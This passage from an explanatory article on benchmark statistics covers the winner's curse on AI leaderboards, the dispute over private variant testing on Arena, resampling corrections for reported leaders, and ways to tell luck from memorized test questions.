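A tester can check a partial score by randomly splitting the tasks into two halves and seeing whether partial credit on the first half predicts complete success on the second better than complete success on the first half does. The check has to use the models the tester wants to compare.

The result depends on the length of the test. The correlation between a partial score and a model's true rate of complete success is

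correlation between the two true scores × √(reliability of the partial score)

Suppose true partial-credit scores and true success rates have a correlation of 0.9, and that on a short test the reliability is 0.8 for partial credit and 0.5 for complete success. Observed partial credit then has a correlation of 0.9 × √0.8, or 0.80, with the true success rate. The observed success rate has a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, so partial credit is the better guide. With nine times as many tasks, the correlations rise to 0.89 for partial credit and 0.95 for complete success, so complete success is better. More tasks reduce the luck in both scores, but the correlation for partial credit can't exceed 0.9 because partial credit doesn't directly measure the ability to finish.

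## Retesting the winners

The baseball team with the best record in the league usually wins fewer games the next year, even if its players are just as good, because a team seldom finishes first without some good luck. By Palmer's figures for the 2010s, the best of 30 teams would typically win about 103 games. Seven or eight of those wins would be luck, so the same team would win about 96 if it played the season again.

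Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Even if each score on a leaderboard is as likely to be too low as too high, the highest score is too high on average.

### The best of ten

Suppose an AI company trains ten equally good variants of a model and tests each on Arena until its rating has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of the ten ratings will be about 7.7 points too high. With two variants the average error is 2.8 points, and with 50 it is 11.2. Four times as many votes per variant would halve these errors.

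In practice, variants usually differ in skill, and then only part of the winner's lead is luck. The part due to skill is the lead times the reliability, as in the shrinkage formula. In the table, the standard error stays at 5 points, and only the spread in skill among the ten variants changes.

| Standard deviation of true ratings | Winner's rating above the average variant | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
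| 0 | 7.7 | 0 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 1.9 |

As the real differences grow, the winner's lead gets larger but contains less luck. The tests are still useful to the company. In the second row, the truly best variant is on average 7.7 points better than the average one, and the company gets 5.4 of those points by choosing the top rating. But it shouldn't expect the winner to keep its 10.9-point lead in a retest. Shrinking the scores by the right amount removes this luck, so an evaluator who has already done that doesn't need to correct the winner's score again.

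### Private variants on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, examined how companies choose which variant to publish. The researchers' records of 2 million Arena battles covered 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, in which they asked the anonymous models who had trained them.

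*The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic labs. Counting Arena's separate leaderboard for images, Meta had 43. According to the paper's conference version, Meta made one model public, which took second place. If all 27 variants had been equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would have been about 10 points too high. That is more than the 7 points that separated Gemini 4 Carbon from Gemini 4 Argon at the top of Arena's table in November 2026.

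The researchers acknowledge that Cohere's models compete on Arena, and their complaints about unequal treatment began with those models. They found that some companies' models appeared much more often than others. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was in 34 of the 100 battles they collected on one day, while no model from the non-profit lab Allen AI was ever in more than 3.5% of a day's battles. Luck can't explain a tenfold difference, although comparing each provider's highest daily rate does exaggerate the gap, because Google had more than 20 models in the data and the start-up Reka had one, so Google had many more chances of a high figure. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

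Extra battles don't raise a model's expected rating, but they give its developer more examples of what Arena users ask. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score hardly changed. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself, but it is good evidence that developers can train for Arena's kind of question without improving the model in general.

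### Two simulations of the same selection

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulates a company that tests many variants and publishes the best. The variants' true ratings varied around an average of 1,200. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. By the arithmetic above, the variants' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first figure and about 27 to produce the second. The size of the gain depends almost entirely on the spread the researchers chose.

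Arena instead simulated identical submissions, starting from real votes, and found a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says the effect is an order of magnitude smaller than claimed and that the original simulation confused real differences between variants with noise.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena nearly agree on the gain for identical variants. An appendix to the paper calculates a gain of 17.7 points for the same 50 tests, but its approximation gives slightly high values. With the exact average for the highest of 50 draws, the paper's standard error of 6.3 points implies a gain of about 14 points, compared with Arena's 11.

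The large figures come from variants that really differ. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the appendix puts the gain from 50 variants at about 56 points and describes all of it as bias. By the same reasoning as in the table, about nine tenths of that gain is real. Arena is right that finding the best model is part of a benchmark's job, and a company that publishes its best variant has not misled anyone about the real part of the gain. The researchers still have a reasonable argument about fairness, because a company that may test 50 variants will probably find one that suits Arena's voters better than a rival's single submission, even if the rival's models are better on average.

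The simulations also differ in what happens after the selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* looks at the rating when the company picks its winner, while Arena stresses that a published model keeps collecting votes. Luck in the first 3,000 votes doesn't carry over to new ones, so if all votes count equally, an 11-point error shrinks to 6.6 points after 2,000 more votes and to about 1 point after 27,000 more.

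The researchers also tested models privately on the real Arena. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Both ratings had 95% margins of about 20 points, and two equally good models with such margins typically end up about 12 points apart. The 17-point gap is therefore ordinary luck, as Arena pointed out, but a company that could withdraw the lower score would still have gained. Two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B received 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the variants.

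### What Arena changed

LMSYS published its policy on private testing in March 2024. Arena would test unreleased models anonymously, share the results with their developers and then remove the models. But in its 2025 reply Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy had left this unclear.

A retest also has to cover the released model to be useful. After the Llama 4 release, Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that the public could download. More votes for the customized model would have given a more precise rating of a model that people couldn't use.

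After the dispute, LMArena began marking some scores as "provisional". If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score stayed provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's April 2026 policy dropped the threshold of ten. Arena now marks the score of any model that was anonymous before its release as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", but the policy doesn't specify how many. A developer that wants a score on launch day must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

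A more recent version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and still allows several private variants, whose results only the developer sees. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended. It has not adopted the two recommendations that would limit selection directly, which were to publish every private variant's score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per developer at a time. Readers can therefore see that a score is preliminary but not how many variants the winner beat.

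### How many models could be first

The winner's curse affects a leaderboard even if no developer tests anything privately, because readers pick out the top score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect on SWE-bench Verified, where 173 models had attempted the same 500 tasks and two shared the lead at 79.2%.

They drew about 270 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the models on those tasks. They then compared the winner's score on the drawn tasks with the same model's score on all 500. The excess reproduces the winner's curse on a smaller set of tasks. They averaged it over 5,000 draws and scaled it down to allow for the larger number of tasks in the real benchmark. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks matters when models are nearly tied, because with full-sized draws, small gaps in the original scores, which may be due to luck, would influence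 the ranking too much.

The leaders' score was about 0.9 points too high. That error is larger than seven of the 13 increases in this benchmark's record in 2025. In the random draws, the two leaders came first only 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place model came first 26.4% of the time.

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues used half of a benchmark's tasks to choose the leader and the other half to rescore it. Over 14 benchmarks, with 200 random splits of each, the correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Both figures are larger than they would be on complete benchmarks because scores from half the tasks are noisier. The correction accounts only for the luck of which tasks are on the test, so it doesn't remove the advantage a model gets from having memorized some of the answers, which is the same in every draw.

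The model with the top score may not be the best one, even when we know how much that score is inflated. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) used data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open-weight models, and repeatedly drew new sets of prompts. The top-scoring model was the best only 0% to 58% of the time. The figures can be this low when many models are nearly tied, because at least one of the best model's rivals will usually have better luck.

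The usual confidence intervals don't help here, because each is valid for one model that the reader chose in advance, not for whichever model came first. *The Leaderboard Lottery* instead calculates a set of plausible winners, with a method called multiple comparisons with the best. It compares each model with the strongest of the others on the same resampled prompts, and removes the model only if luck can't explain how far it is behind. The threshold allows for the many comparisons, so that the set includes the truly best model at least 95% of the time. On six benchmark tasks, these sets contained between 8 and 35 models. (Xu and colleagues put 13 models in SWE-bench Verified's top tier, but they used overlapping 80% ranges of ranks, which don't carry the same guarantee.)

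When a test leaves 35 plausible winners, the models may be about equally good, in which case a buyer loses little by choosing the cheapest. Or the test may have been too short to reveal large differences. To tell these cases apart, the buyer needs to know how large the gaps could plausibly be, as well as which models are in the set.

### Systems that developers have tuned

Developers often choose among many ways of using one model. They may try dozens of instructions on the same questions, keep the one that scores best, and report that score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol called SIREN for such cases.

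The developer finishes the search and freezes a shortlist of candidates, then takes a pool of questions that the search never used and splits it at random into two halves. The scores on one half determine how much weight each candidate gets, and the other half measures how well the weighted mixture does. The developer repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. A question can still influence the weights in one split and the score in another, but never both in the same split. The confidence interval accounts for both kinds of influence.

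Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on 176 combinations of 11 open-weight models, two MMLU-Pro subjects (mathematics and law), two search methods and four search budgets. For a reference value, they applied SIREN's rule to a very large number of splits. The best candidate's score on the whole pool averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above this reference, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of it. In 167 of the 176 combinations, SIREN gave the same result as the reference on whether tuning had beaten the default instructions, compared with 109 for the best candidate's score.

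Most of that gap seems to come from the choice of reference rather than luck. SIREN gives a candidate that scores 40% only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%, so its final figure is close to a plain average of the shortlist, and the best candidate is naturally above that average. When Zhang and colleagues compared each figure with what its own rule achieved on fresh questions, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the best candidate's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right about the benefit of tuning in 165 of the 176 cases. The winner's curse was evidently small here, probably because there were at most ten candidates and more than 1,000 questions.

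A developer who intends to use the best candidate should therefore choose a single winner on the first half of each split and score it on the second, but this makes confidence intervals less reliable when candidates are nearly tied. In a simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time with a single winner, compared with at least 93.7% with SIREN's gradual weights.

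The main drawback is the need for extra questions and model runs. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,251 questions in one subject and 1,101 in the other, in addition to the 100 used for the search. With a shortlist of ten, the model has to answer each question ten times, so the larger pool requires 12,510 answers instead of the 1,251 needed to test one finished system. The ten splits can reuse those answers. The guarantee also covers only the current shortlist. A second search with the same budget might find better or worse candidates, and the developer would have to repeat the search to find out how much their quality varies.

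### Luck or memorized questions

When a leading model does worse on new questions, it may have been lucky the first time, the new questions may be harder, or it may have memorized some of the old ones. Each of these causes affects scores across the leaderboard differently.

| Cause | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the first test | Fall towards the average | Rise towards the average |
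| Harder new questions | Fall | Fall |
| Memorized old questions | Fall further if exposed | Fall if exposed, unless regression outweighs it |

On the invented leaderboard of 20 models, regression to the mean should lower the leader's score from 76% to 74.6%, as calculated earlier, and raise a score of 64% to 65.4%. Suppose models that could not have seen the old questions score 3 points lower on the new test than regression predicts. The new questions are then about 3 points harder, so the leader should score about 71.6%.

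If the leader scores 67% instead, it is 4.6 points below the prediction. Chance typically moves such a result by about 1.9 points, so luck alone would produce a shortfall this large in about one case in 100. That would be fairly strong evidence of exposure if the tester had suspected this model in advance. But the winner's curse also applies to picking the largest shortfall, so if the tester had searched all 20 models for it, there would be about a 16% chance of finding one at least this large without any memorization.

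GSM1k, a private set of questions written to match a public arithmetic benchmark, was an early test of this kind. According to *NitiBench+* (2026), several model families did up to 13 percent worse on it. Regression to the mean can't explain a drop limited to certain families unless those families also had the highest scores on the public benchmark.

A more recent comparison, *MCP-Atlas* (2026), tests how well agents use real software tools on 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models did better on the public half. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models, while Kimi K2.5 did 0.8 points better on the private half. The gaps were no larger for models with higher overall scores, which is evidence against regression to the mean as the main cause.

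The public tasks may be easier, which would explain a gap that all the models share. It would not so easily explain why the gap is more than twice as large for OpenAI's models as for the open-source ones, though models from one company may also be good at the same kinds of task. *MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that any model had seen the tasks. A model trained before the public tasks came out would be a useful control, because its gap can't come from memorizing them.

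Public questions can also be harder than private ones. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models scored 3.8 points lower on the 30 public questions than on the 112 private ones. A direct comparison of the two scores would therefore not have revealed a 3-point gain from memorizing public answers.

Not every public benchmark shows signs of exposure. *GIM* (2026) estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately from public and private tasks, and the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.97. No configuration did conspicuously better on the public tasks. This is good evidence against large advantages for particular models, but it doesn't rule out an equal benefit to all of them, which would only have made the public tasks look easier.

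Testers can also look for memorized questions directly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, could reproduce complete questions and reference answers from 20 benchmarks, although the prompt did not contain the answers. Counting those items as wrong lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. This correction is probably too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorized. Replacing the leaked items with new ones would be fairer.

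In a controlled experiment, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) put copies of a mathematics test into the training data of small language models. Even one copy improved results beyond what the fitted trend predicted for training on clean data with unlimited computing power. Further training on other material weakened the effect, so a model whose score drops after such training may have forgotten memorized answers rather than become worse at mathematics. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models, so the size of the effect may differ in those.

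Private questions remove the advantage of memorization, but they don't remove the winner's curse or protect against repeated use of the same public score. One entrant in a competition to measure muscles in ultrasound images described the problem in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026). Changes that greatly improved the public score also helped on the private images, but small improvements did not carry over. With noise of 0.005 to 0.008 points, a change that seemed to gain 0.003 had only about a 60% to 70% chance of being a real improvement. Each time the entrant kept a change because the public score had risen, they also added some luck to that score.

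Competition organizers have known about this problem for years. *The Ladder* (2015) proposed a leaderboard that gives an accurate score only for the best entry so far, because this is easier to maintain under repeated submissions than accurate scores for every entry. *NitiBench+*, a test of Thai law, takes the simpler precaution of publishing one set of questions, keeping a second private for the leaderboard and holding another 672 questions in reserve in case the second set leaks. For the first 13 models tested, scores on the first two sets differed by at most 0.16 points, so a much larger gap for a later model would be a clear warning.
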